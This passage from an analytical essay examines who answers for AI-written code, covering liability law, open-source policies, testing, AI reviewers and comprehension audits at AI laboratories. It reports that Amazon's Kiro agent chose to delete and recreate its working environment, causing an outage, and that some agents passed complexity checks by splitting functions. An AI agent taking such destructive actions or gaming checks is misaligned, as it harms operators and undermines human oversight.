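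One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe that started the accident, and had chosen to keep the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the public story left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

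Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little training to do. Engineers who depend on agents could face a similar problem when they have to take over in an emergency.

A reviewer who approves hundreds of agent changes may also become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for failures they had little control over. Managers decide how many changes to aim for, how many agents to run and how many hours to leave for review. But the reviewer's approval is often the last thing a person does before the code is released, so investigators will find it quickly. If managers set a target that made careful reading impossible, the record of any particular change won't show it.

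The comparison with Three Mile Island is limited, because the operators there had minutes to act on misleading instruments, whereas a reviewer usually has the whole change on screen and can ask for more time. An engineer who starts twenty agents and chooses to merge their work unread has a good deal of control, and deserves more of the blame than one whose company penalises delay. A useful test is whether the reviewer could have refused the change without being penalised.

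People in a moral crumple zone sometimes share the blame. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, but not the company. Police found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but others had designed a car that relied on one person watching the road for hours with almost nothing to do.

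### Two failures and the companies' accounts

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon called this user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

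Amazon may well be right about the cause, since tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion. But "user error" is a narrow description of a failure that also involved the agent's choice and the company's access controls. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in not blaming the tool. With its new review rule, Amazon treats the failure as a weakness in its own process, which seems more accurate.

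The other case concerns Lovable, whose product builds apps from written requests. According to *AI Is Writing More Code Than Humans Can Review* (Kohli, 2026), a security researcher reported in March 2026 that Lovable's apps were leaking customer data. HackerOne, which handles such reports, closed this one as a duplicate, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days until the researcher went public. Lovable first denied the problem, then blamed its documentation, then HackerOne.

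Kohli runs Sauce Labs, which sells software testing, and he treats the leak as an example of AI shipping code that nobody answers for. His account doesn't establish that an AI wrote the faulty code, or that careful reading would have caught the fault. A company can also give three different explanations for a fault in code that people wrote. The delay is better evidence of an accountability problem, because the researcher reported the fault and got a response only after 48 days and a public complaint.

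### Whether the engineer or the firm should answer

In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann expects the blame to fall on individual engineers, because nobody can hold a language model accountable and both its maker and the engineers' managers will deny responsibility. The maker will say it never intended the model to work without human supervision, and the managers will say they were paying the engineers to take care of technical matters.

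Seven months later, *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) dropped the assumption that reading code makes it safe. Seemann was responding to Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, who had announced in July that he no longer read his agents' code and relied on many layers of tests. Seemann notes that Martin has since walked back his use of that system. Seemann first wondered how Martin could know that the code was correct, but then conceded that human inspection had always missed errors and that a fully automated process might one day make fewer of them.

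Better software would still make some mistakes, and a few might be as serious as the fault in the Therac-25, a machine that gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Seemann imagines a judge telling an engineer that the court can't imprison the model but can sentence the person who signed off on the release. If he is right, better software would make such trials rarer, but the person who signed off would still be the one tried.

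His main example is James Robert Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over software that cheated emissions tests. The example doesn't fit the argument very well, because Liang knew what the software did and pleaded guilty to conspiracy for helping design the cheating. Courts seldom imprison people for faults they didn't know about, unless those people were extremely careless. Volkswagen also pleaded guilty and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and one of its managers was sentenced to seven years, compared with Liang's 40 months. An engineer who innocently approves a bad change is much more likely to lose a job than to go to prison.

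The usual reply to Seemann is that firms have always answered for code their managers never read. In most legal systems, an employer pays for harm that employees cause through their work, so customers don't have to find out which programmer made the mistake. Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement after two crashes of its 737 MAX that involved faulty flight-control software. US prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. *The Final Bottleneck* compares software with textile mills, where the factory, rather than the individual weaver, became responsible for bad cloth. But Ronacher doubts that software will feel the same, and says it isn't yet clear how accountability would move upwards.

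The reply is convincing about compensation but less so about explanation, because managers who hadn't read the code could usually ask someone who had, and now there may be no such person.

Since 2002, US law has required chief executives to certify company accounts that other people prepare, and to take responsibility for the internal controls that make those accounts reliable. An executive could certify unread code in the same way if the company had controls that worked.

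Lawmakers can also choose who is responsible. Denmark approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the person behind the wheel remains responsible, and Seemann expects people to accept that risk because accidents are rare. In California, Kohli reports, police have been able since July to ticket the company that runs a driverless car, and the state now treats that company as the driver. A rule for software could follow either model, but California's puts the penalty on the party that can change the code.

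### What open-source projects require

Kohli argues that engineering has always needed both a named person who answers for the work and evidence that others can check. Most open-source projects that have a policy on AI allow people to use it, as long as a person takes responsibility for the result. The policies differ in how much that person has to understand.

Linux developers add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to every change. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the legal right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a person can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

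The sign-off itself requires only the name of a responsible person and a claim about copyright. A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, also tells contributors to "understand and to be able to defend everything you submit". If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Maintainers may also ask for a fuller explanation to check that the contributor knows how the code works.

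Linux kernel developers found it hard to keep track of which code came from AI. The policy released with Linux 7.0 asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut this to a note that a language model had helped, arguing that naming models was free advertising with little practical value. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that by October only about 10% of 18,533 commits to Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was far more common. Some contributors didn't know about the tag, and others left it out on purpose. The policy no longer mentions the tag, but the companion guidelines still ask people to be open about the tools they used.

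Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued during that debate that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. He suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers. Agents are much less predictable than compilers, but his position makes sense for a project that can't reliably tell who used AI, because maintainers can question a contributor about any change, whether or not it is tagged as AI-assisted.

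Some projects are stricter. Under its *AI Policy*, GCC, the free compiler that Carlini's agents used as a reference, declines any "legally significant" contribution that includes AI-generated content. The GNU project's rule of thumb for "legally significant" is more than about 15 lines, so the main concern is apparently copyright. GCC makes an exception for tests. Every contribution it accepts must come from a person who understands the change and can answer questions about it, and a person must decide to include it. The project plans to review the policy by the start of 2027. QEMU, which lets one kind of computer imitate another, has declined all AI-generated contributions, but a May 2026 proposal, QEMU's *[PATCH v2] docs/devel*, would relax that rule.

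The *Code of Conduct* of Zig, a programming language with a small core team, bans AI-generated code and prose, and even forbids contributors to use AI to correct their spelling. In *contributor poker and ai*, a member of the project explains that the team bans AI mainly because it treats contributions as a way to find and develop good engineers, and considers people who rely on AI poor prospects. Reviewing a newcomer's code is worth the effort if the newcomer later becomes able to maintain the language. A change from an agent might be just as good, but it wouldn't add anyone to the group of people who can answer for the code.

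All of these rules are hard to enforce, since a contributor can paste a maintainer's questions into a chatbot and send back its answers. Still, unlike the engineer at the bank, open-source maintainers have no manager setting them a target, so they can reject a change they don't trust or leave it waiting.

### What the law and safety standards require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from baby monitors to apps. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists the deadlines:

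- an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or of a severe security incident
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

A manufacturer can send the early warning without understanding its code, but for the later reports it has to work out what went wrong, which it can do after the failure and with an AI's help. The 14-day limit starts only once a fix exists, so it sets no deadline for finding one. The rest of the Act, which the EU scheduled for December 2027, will also require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities without delay and to keep documents that describe how their software's components fit together.

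The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation, dates from 1985 and was revised in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised version explicitly treats software as a product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries without proof of fault. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so customers whom a bank charged twice would have to rely on other laws.

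Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault, so it makes no difference whether anyone read the code. But a company that can't explain its own software would start at a disadvantage, because a court can order it to disclose evidence in a form that people can follow, and must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so.

Aviation authorities ask for much more before a product is released. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, developers of more critical software must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and all source code back to a requirement. They must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. For software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, the standard sets 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them.

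Tracing each piece of code to a requirement would catch some typical coding-agent faults, such as code left over from an abandoned attempt. It would also preserve the link between code and purpose that teams lose when they build up intent debt. An agent could generate these links too, but developers can rely on a tool's unchecked output only after showing that the tool is dependable, which is difficult for a model that can answer the same request in different ways. But traceability can't catch a bad requirement. The 737 MAX's flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, but they had let it act on the reading of a single sensor.

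| Rule | Who answers | Must anyone understand the code? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel policy | The person who signs off | Yes, all of it | Maintainers, by asking questions |
| GCC policy | The person who submits the change | Yes, where it accepts AI-generated code at all | Maintainers, by asking questions |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | The manufacturer | Only enough to report on a failure afterwards | Public authorities |
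| Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | No, but ignorance is no defence | Courts, after someone suffers harm |
| DO-178C | The company seeking approval | It must show why each part of the code exists | Aviation authorities, before release |

The volunteer projects set the highest standard of understanding but rely mostly on trust. The EU laws can impose real penalties but mainly need a company to hold responsible. Only the aviation standard requires detailed evidence in advance, and the effort this takes would cancel much of the speed that makes agents attractive. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify how much they must understand. It also doesn't require engineers to understand code that an AI wrote for them.

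### AI laboratories

Unread code could do the most damage at AI laboratories, because they use it to build their next models. Bodkin and colleagues quote several laboratory employees. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models carry out, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

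These remarks come from a few individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support their proposal for audits of what staff understand. But Anthropic's figures point in the same direction. The company reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. This means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. A person can do all of this without understanding the code. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third of a series of steps he has described in adopting AI. At that step, people intervene only for exceptions, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and limits on what agents receive.

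In 2024, an international group of AI scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, so a laboratory whose staff approve code they don't understand isn't really complying. That is a little too strong, because staff who can withhold approval can still stop the work, but they would have no good way of knowing when to do so.

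The other conditions are also harder to meet at a laboratory. Engineers can usually explain a failure in ordinary software by studying the code, but they can't read a trained model's behaviour from its code. The training code is one of the few parts of the process that people could fully understand, if they read it. A flaw in that code can carry over into the model, where it may be impossible to detect, and correcting it may mean retraining the model at great expense.

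Laboratories also use new models internally before releasing them, while the EU's product laws apply only to what companies put on the market. Even a law that covered internal use could not make a company pay more than it owns. Bodkin and colleagues worry most about a loss of human control over AI. If a flaw in unread training code contributed to such a loss, compensation would not remedy it. Staff would have to understand the code well enough to prevent the loss.

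## Whether tests, AI reviewers and audits can replace reading the code

Reading the code is only one way to find out what software does, and it isn't very reliable. Developers who read carefully, at 200 lines an hour, can still miss nearly half of the defects. Engineers who state precisely what a program must do, test it thoroughly and limit the damage from mistakes might answer for it better than colleagues who skimmed the source code. This is the strongest reply to the argument that teams can't stay accountable for fast-growing AI-generated code, because people can't read everything, and on this view they don't need to.

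Besides catching defects, people who are accountable for software must be able to explain a failure and make a safe change afterwards. A program can pass every check even if nobody can do either.

### Not reading the code on purpose

The programmer Robert C. Martin became the best-known example in July 2026, partly because his book *Clean Code* had urged programmers to write readable code. In the statement that Seemann reproduces, Martin wrote that he could benefit from his agents' productivity only by not reading their code. He had "very high confidence" in it because it had to pass unit tests, tests written as plain-language scenarios, quality metrics, mutation testing and many other checks. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with compilers, whose output programmers don't review either.

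*Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) quotes a 19 August post in which Martin wrote that controlling the agents took all his engineering skills, even though he barely looked at the code. By mid-September he had changed his mind about needing a harness, the system of instructions and checks around an agent. Fowler quotes him as writing that the agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". Martin did not say that he had gone back to reading the code.

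This change weakens Martin's July statement as a defence of accountability. In July he relied on checks that other people could in principle inspect, but by September he relied largely on the agents themselves. He may be right about the agents' quality, but Fowler complains that Martin's posts are short on detail, so outsiders can't tell how many defects got through under either method.

*I No Longer Read My Agents' Code* (Bouchery, 2026) describes a similar practice in more detail. Before any code exists, an agent drafts example cases from a written specification, and Bouchery pushes it to include as many unusual cases as it can find. The agent then turns the cases into a script that queries the application without using an AI model, so no model can invent a passing result. Other checks keep the code readable in case someone has to read it, which is more cautious than treating it like compiler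 output.

### Tests and mutation testing

Teams often judge their tests by coverage, but a test can run a line of code without checking that it does the right thing. Mutation testing is a stricter measure, in which a tool makes a small deliberate error in the code and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, the tests have a gap.

Suppose a bank charges a fee when a balance is less than zero. One test checks that a customer who is $50 overdrawn pays the fee, and another checks that a customer with $50 doesn't. Together they run every line. A mutation testing tool then changes the condition to "less than or equal to zero". Both tests still pass, although a customer with a balance of zero would now pay the fee. A third test with that balance would catch the change. If the tool makes 200 such changes and the tests catch 180 of them, the mutation score is 90%. Some changes don't affect what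 the program does, so a perfect score isn't always possible.

In 2014, René Just and colleagues compared these artificial errors with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Of the real faults, 73% corresponded to common kinds of artificial error, while 17% corresponded to none. A high score is therefore good but incomplete evidence that the tests would catch a real fault.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing power, because the tool reruns tests for every change. If a set of tests takes a minute, 10,000 changes take almost a week on one machine. But many machines can share the work and agents can write the missing tests, so the method can scale with the amount of code.

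The main weakness of mutation testing is that it compares the tests with the code, not with what people wanted. In the case of the bank whose software counted two payments on one day as two overdrafts, an agent that misread the rule could also write a test that expects two charges. Almost any change to the calculation would make that test fail, so the mutation score would be excellent even though customers would still be charged twice. Seemann similarly considers missing tests the most common mistake in test-driven development.

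More AI-written tests may not solve this problem, because ten tests from one model could share the same misunderstanding. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 paper in which the errors of AI-generated checks clustered tightly, while human errors varied widely.

Randomised testing reduces the need for people to think of test cases themselves. An engineer states a rule that must always hold, such as "a transfer never changes the total amount of money", and a computer checks it on a huge number of inputs. Luu describes a hardware team that relied on such tests and had no code review by default. When he left in 2013, about 1,000 machines were generating and running tests for roughly 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers. About 80% of the machines worked on new tests, and running all the older tests took three months.

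So testing can replace routine review, at least for that kind of work. But the team had one test engineer for every designer, and hardware designers usually have an exact description of what each instruction should do. The example doesn't show that a company can drop review to save time without a similar investment in testing.

### Specifications and proof

Tests check examples, while a specification describes what the software should do in general. *What Survived Contact* (2026), which compares two industry retreats, reports agreement that rigour moves into specifications, tests and type systems when agents write the code. A specification also helps people explain and change the software, because it records what people intended. Bouchery argues that without an up-to-date specification, an agent has to work out how the application works from its code, and may change one part without seeing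 that another depends on it.

A person should write the specification, or at least check it closely, so that the tests and reviewers can compare the code with something that didn't come from the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites an industrial trial in which an AI reviewer worked from human-written specifications. Developers adopted its suggestions 90.9% more often than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. They evidently found its suggestions more useful, though adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were right.

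Machine-checked proof takes this approach furthest. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, and then a person or an AI writes a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. A small, trusted program checks each step and rejects any that are wrong, so the proof's author doesn't need to be trustworthy.

Compilers provide good evidence that machine-checked proofs prevent faults. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported feeding random programs to many C compilers. Every conventional compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof, they found faults only in the unproved parts.

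With the proof, people have to understand the specification instead of the code, and the specification can itself be long. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and the specification for its 2009 proof ran to 4,900 lines. That proof took about 20 person-years. Agents could now do much of that work, but people would still have to judge whether the specification was right. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. The bank could prove that its code never charges anyone twice for one overdraft, and the same code could still leak customers' names.

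For less critical software, people might read a shorter form of the program instead. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley argues that code no longer needs to be readable by people, and has an AI explain a function in one programming language by translating it into another. Fowler replies that code still has a role as something to show the reader. He also describes an exercise by Sam Ruby in which some web software was about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that AI models process) in Ruby and 4 million in C. A reader can rely on the Ruby version because a compiler produced the C version from it by fixed rules. An AI's summary of a codebase may be equally short, but no fixed rules guarantee that it matches the code.

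### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads a pull request, searches the rest of the codebase and lists possible problems. It can cover far more code than people can, as it did at the company that set out to double its output. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that AI tools identified only about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. In November, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reported that the strongest review agent it tested detected about a third of known defects.

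Yang, He and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study of whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people had found the other half afterwards. The AI agents reviewed each pull request without being told that it contained a bug, and got credit if the bug was among their five most serious findings.

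The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. A model from the same family released five months earlier caught 47.7% of all the bugs. The test shows that an AI reviewer can catch many bugs that people miss, and newer models may catch more. It doesn't show whether AI reviewers are better than people, because Yang and colleagues sorted the bugs by whether human reviewers had found them.

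If human reviewers catch half of a team's 100 bugs, 50 get through. If the team doubles its output and produces 200 bugs, and an AI reviewer catches 72% of them, 56 get through. The two catch rates come from different kinds of test, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests how a company could replace most of its human review without a visible rise in failures.

Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two private codebases at a large company. More of the bugs there could be confirmed only with knowledge of the wider project. This code was also not in the models' training data, whereas some of the open-source bugs and their fixes may have been. Most companies' code is private, so the lower results are probably a better guide for them.

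The agents did worse on large and varied changes, on bugs that depended on distant parts of the codebase, and on less severe bugs. They sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and the best model ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps. Prompts that encouraged the agents to explore raised performance by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more, while using several agents raised it by 4.7% and cost more than five times as much.

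AI reviewers also raise false alarms, which Yang and colleagues' main measure doesn't count. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models tend to criticise correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. False alarms waste the time of people who read them, and in a fully automatic system an agent might respond to one by changing correct code. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but didn't increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time.

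The author and the reviewer may also make the same mistakes, and so may two reviewers. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 28% of bugs. Adding a second reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the first's would cut that to about 8% (0.28 × 0.28), but adding one that missed all the same bugs would leave it at 28%.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a second model catches more errors than the original model reviewing its own work. The test used 30 pieces of AI-written code and text containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a stronger model from another company caught 56.7%. But two reviews by the stronger model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the stronger model's ability rather than its independence from the first. The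 study was small, and its sole researcher excluded some sessions because the records were unreliable. Song also cites a larger analysis of test questions, which found that when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using a more accurate reviewer won't necessarily make the review more independent.

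### Limiting what people have to understand

Good modular design can greatly reduce how much code people need to know. Suppose a system has a million lines in 20 modules of 50,000 lines, and a 500-line description is enough to use each module safely. An engineer who works on one module needs to know its 50,000 lines and the descriptions of the other 19, or 59,500 lines. Reading those at 200 lines an hour takes about 300 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole system.

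threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* applies this to AI-written code. Its author often doesn't review the code that controls how a product looks, as long as it looks good and works, but keeps it separate from critical code and reads the latter. The author recommends this only as a deliberate choice for one part of a project, and gives no measurements of how well it works.

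Dividing code into modules limits the damage from a fault only if the modules are actually isolated from each other. A screen that only displays an account balance can do limited harm, but if its code holds a password for the whole customer database, it can leak all of that data. Modules that seem separate can also affect each other by writing to the same database or using up the same memory. Automatic checks can reject code that uses another module's internal parts, and strict permissions can limit what a faulty module can reach. Neither requires a person to read the code, but someone has to decide where the boundaries belong.

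Teams can also limit how fast the code changes. The programmer Steve Yegge uses a large group of agents to develop an online game with about a dozen people and a few hundred active players. Fowler quotes Yegge's warning that "everything starts breaking around you" unless AI works at human speeds. Fowler favours a "human-governable speed" that could rise as people learn to manage agents better. One game is weak evidence, but problems arose even in such a small community.

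A team could limit complexity, for example by blocking any change that pushes a function's cyclomatic complexity above 10 until an agent simplifies it. This check is automatic and inexpensive, but agents can pass it by cutting long functions into pieces, as some did when they received complexity reports. Cleaner code also costs less to check later. Fowler describes an experiment by Borg on 465 pull requests, in which having agents review and fix code cost 22% to 35% less when the code had a high CodeHealth score than when it had a low one.

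But a codebase can stay tidy and still outgrow its team, so a team that wants to keep understanding its code also needs to limit how much it adds. The team in the earlier illustration could add at most 20,000 lines a month without eventually losing track of more than half of its code. If its agents could produce 100,000 lines a month, it would have to give up four-fifths of their output. It could give up less by exempting isolated, low-risk modules. The limit would still slow the team down, so a company with fast competitors will be tempted to raise it.

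### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors. The audit examines their understanding, whereas the methods above all examine or restrict the code. They don't need to have read every line, and could have learned the system by running experiments or questioning an agent. The proposal is for AI laboratories, but Bodkin and colleagues consider wider use in software engineering a promising research direction.

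The auditors follow a laboratory's work and choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model. It may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. The auditors study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare.

The meeting resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it changed during development. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one member must be able to answer questions. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does,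 since nobody in the field fully can.

The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work:

- A pass means that the team showed acceptable understanding throughout.
- A conditional pass gives the team a deadline to fill less serious gaps.
- A failure halts every release that depends on the contribution, including use inside the laboratory, until the auditors confirm that the team has corrected the problem.

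A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

The auditors can't examine everything, so they sample. If 10% of contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with a probability of 0.9, and *n* of them all pass with a probability of 0.9ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ. With 21 audits this is 89%, and with 22 it is just over 90%. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for other cases:

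| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers barely depend on how much work the laboratory produces. Twenty-two random audits are about as informative for 5,000 contributions as for 500, so auditors could keep up with growth that would overwhelm reviewers. But if 500 of the 5,000 would fail, 22 audits would find only about two of them. The rest would remain unless the risk of an audit led staff to understand their work better.

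A clean record also does not rule out problems. If 5% of contributions would fail, there is a 32% chance that 22 audits would find nothing wrong. The table assumes that auditors never pass a team that should fail. If they missed one such team in five, they would need 28 audits instead of 22 to have the same 90% chance.

Bodkin and colleagues had not tried the audits when they published the proposal in October 2026. They describe a pilot in which two outside auditors, with no power to halt anything, would carry out 22 audits over about three months. Its success criteria include at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. The pilot would also count minor gaps in understanding, since outright failures may be too rare to test the method. If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits had missed the gaps.

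The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of the staff's, not counting training and setting up access. In 1,000 hours, people could carefully read about 200,000 lines of code, so a small company might do better to read its code instead. Sampling makes sense for a laboratory that produces far more code than anyone could read. The estimate leaves out the time staff would need to understand their work well enough to pass, which may be the largest part of the total. Bodkin and colleagues would probably regard getting staff to understand their work as the purpose of the audits.

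Another objection is that the audits would scapegoat engineers for failing to understand more work than anyone could. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team answers collectively, an executive has to correct a failure, and a poor result must not affect anyone's performance review or lead to discipline. Coworkers would still know whose work had stopped a release. But a failed audit would at least record that the team had taken on too much, whereas an approved pull request suggests that everything was in order.

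Competition is a harder problem, because a laboratory that halts work while its rivals continue has a reason to weaken the audits or choose lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues rely on independent auditors and public reports to prevent this, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. They acknowledge that neither company has agreed to let evaluators test what its staff understand, and that legally requiring audits at all laboratories would be the strongest protection. Without that requirement, a laboratory could drop the audits as soon as they slowed its work.

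### How much understanding different software needs

Most software is less dangerous than a laboratory's training code, and some needs no reading at all. Examples in *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) include personal tools, prototypes and throwaway automation whose results people can check directly. The article contrasts these with healthcare, finance, aviation and other fields where a mistake can lose money, kill people or have legal consequences. Between these extremes, understanding the code matters more when the system has more users, and less when it contains failures well and engineers can detect them early.

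The table sorts software by what a mistake could cost. The boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| Kind of software | What people need to understand | What can replace or support reading |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway scripts, prototypes, personal tools | What a correct result looks like | Checking the results |
| Screens and internal tools with few permissions | What data the code can reach and how to switch it off | Tests, strict permissions, quick reverts |
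| Ordinary business software | The overall design, the main rules and the reasons for them | Specifications that people have checked, mutation testing, AI review of routine changes |
| Payments, personal data, access control | The critical code itself, known to more than one person | The same checks, in addition to human review |
| Safety-critical systems, training code for advanced AI | Every requirement, the design and how each part can fail | Independent verification, proof where practical and comprehension audits, all in addition to human review |

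Software can also move down this table without anyone rewriting it. A prototype that nobody read may attract customers, and a tool built for one team may become part of the payment system. The checks that were enough for the software's first use will probably still pass. A team therefore needs to reconsider what it must understand whenever it gives the software more users, data or permissions, and before other code depends on it.
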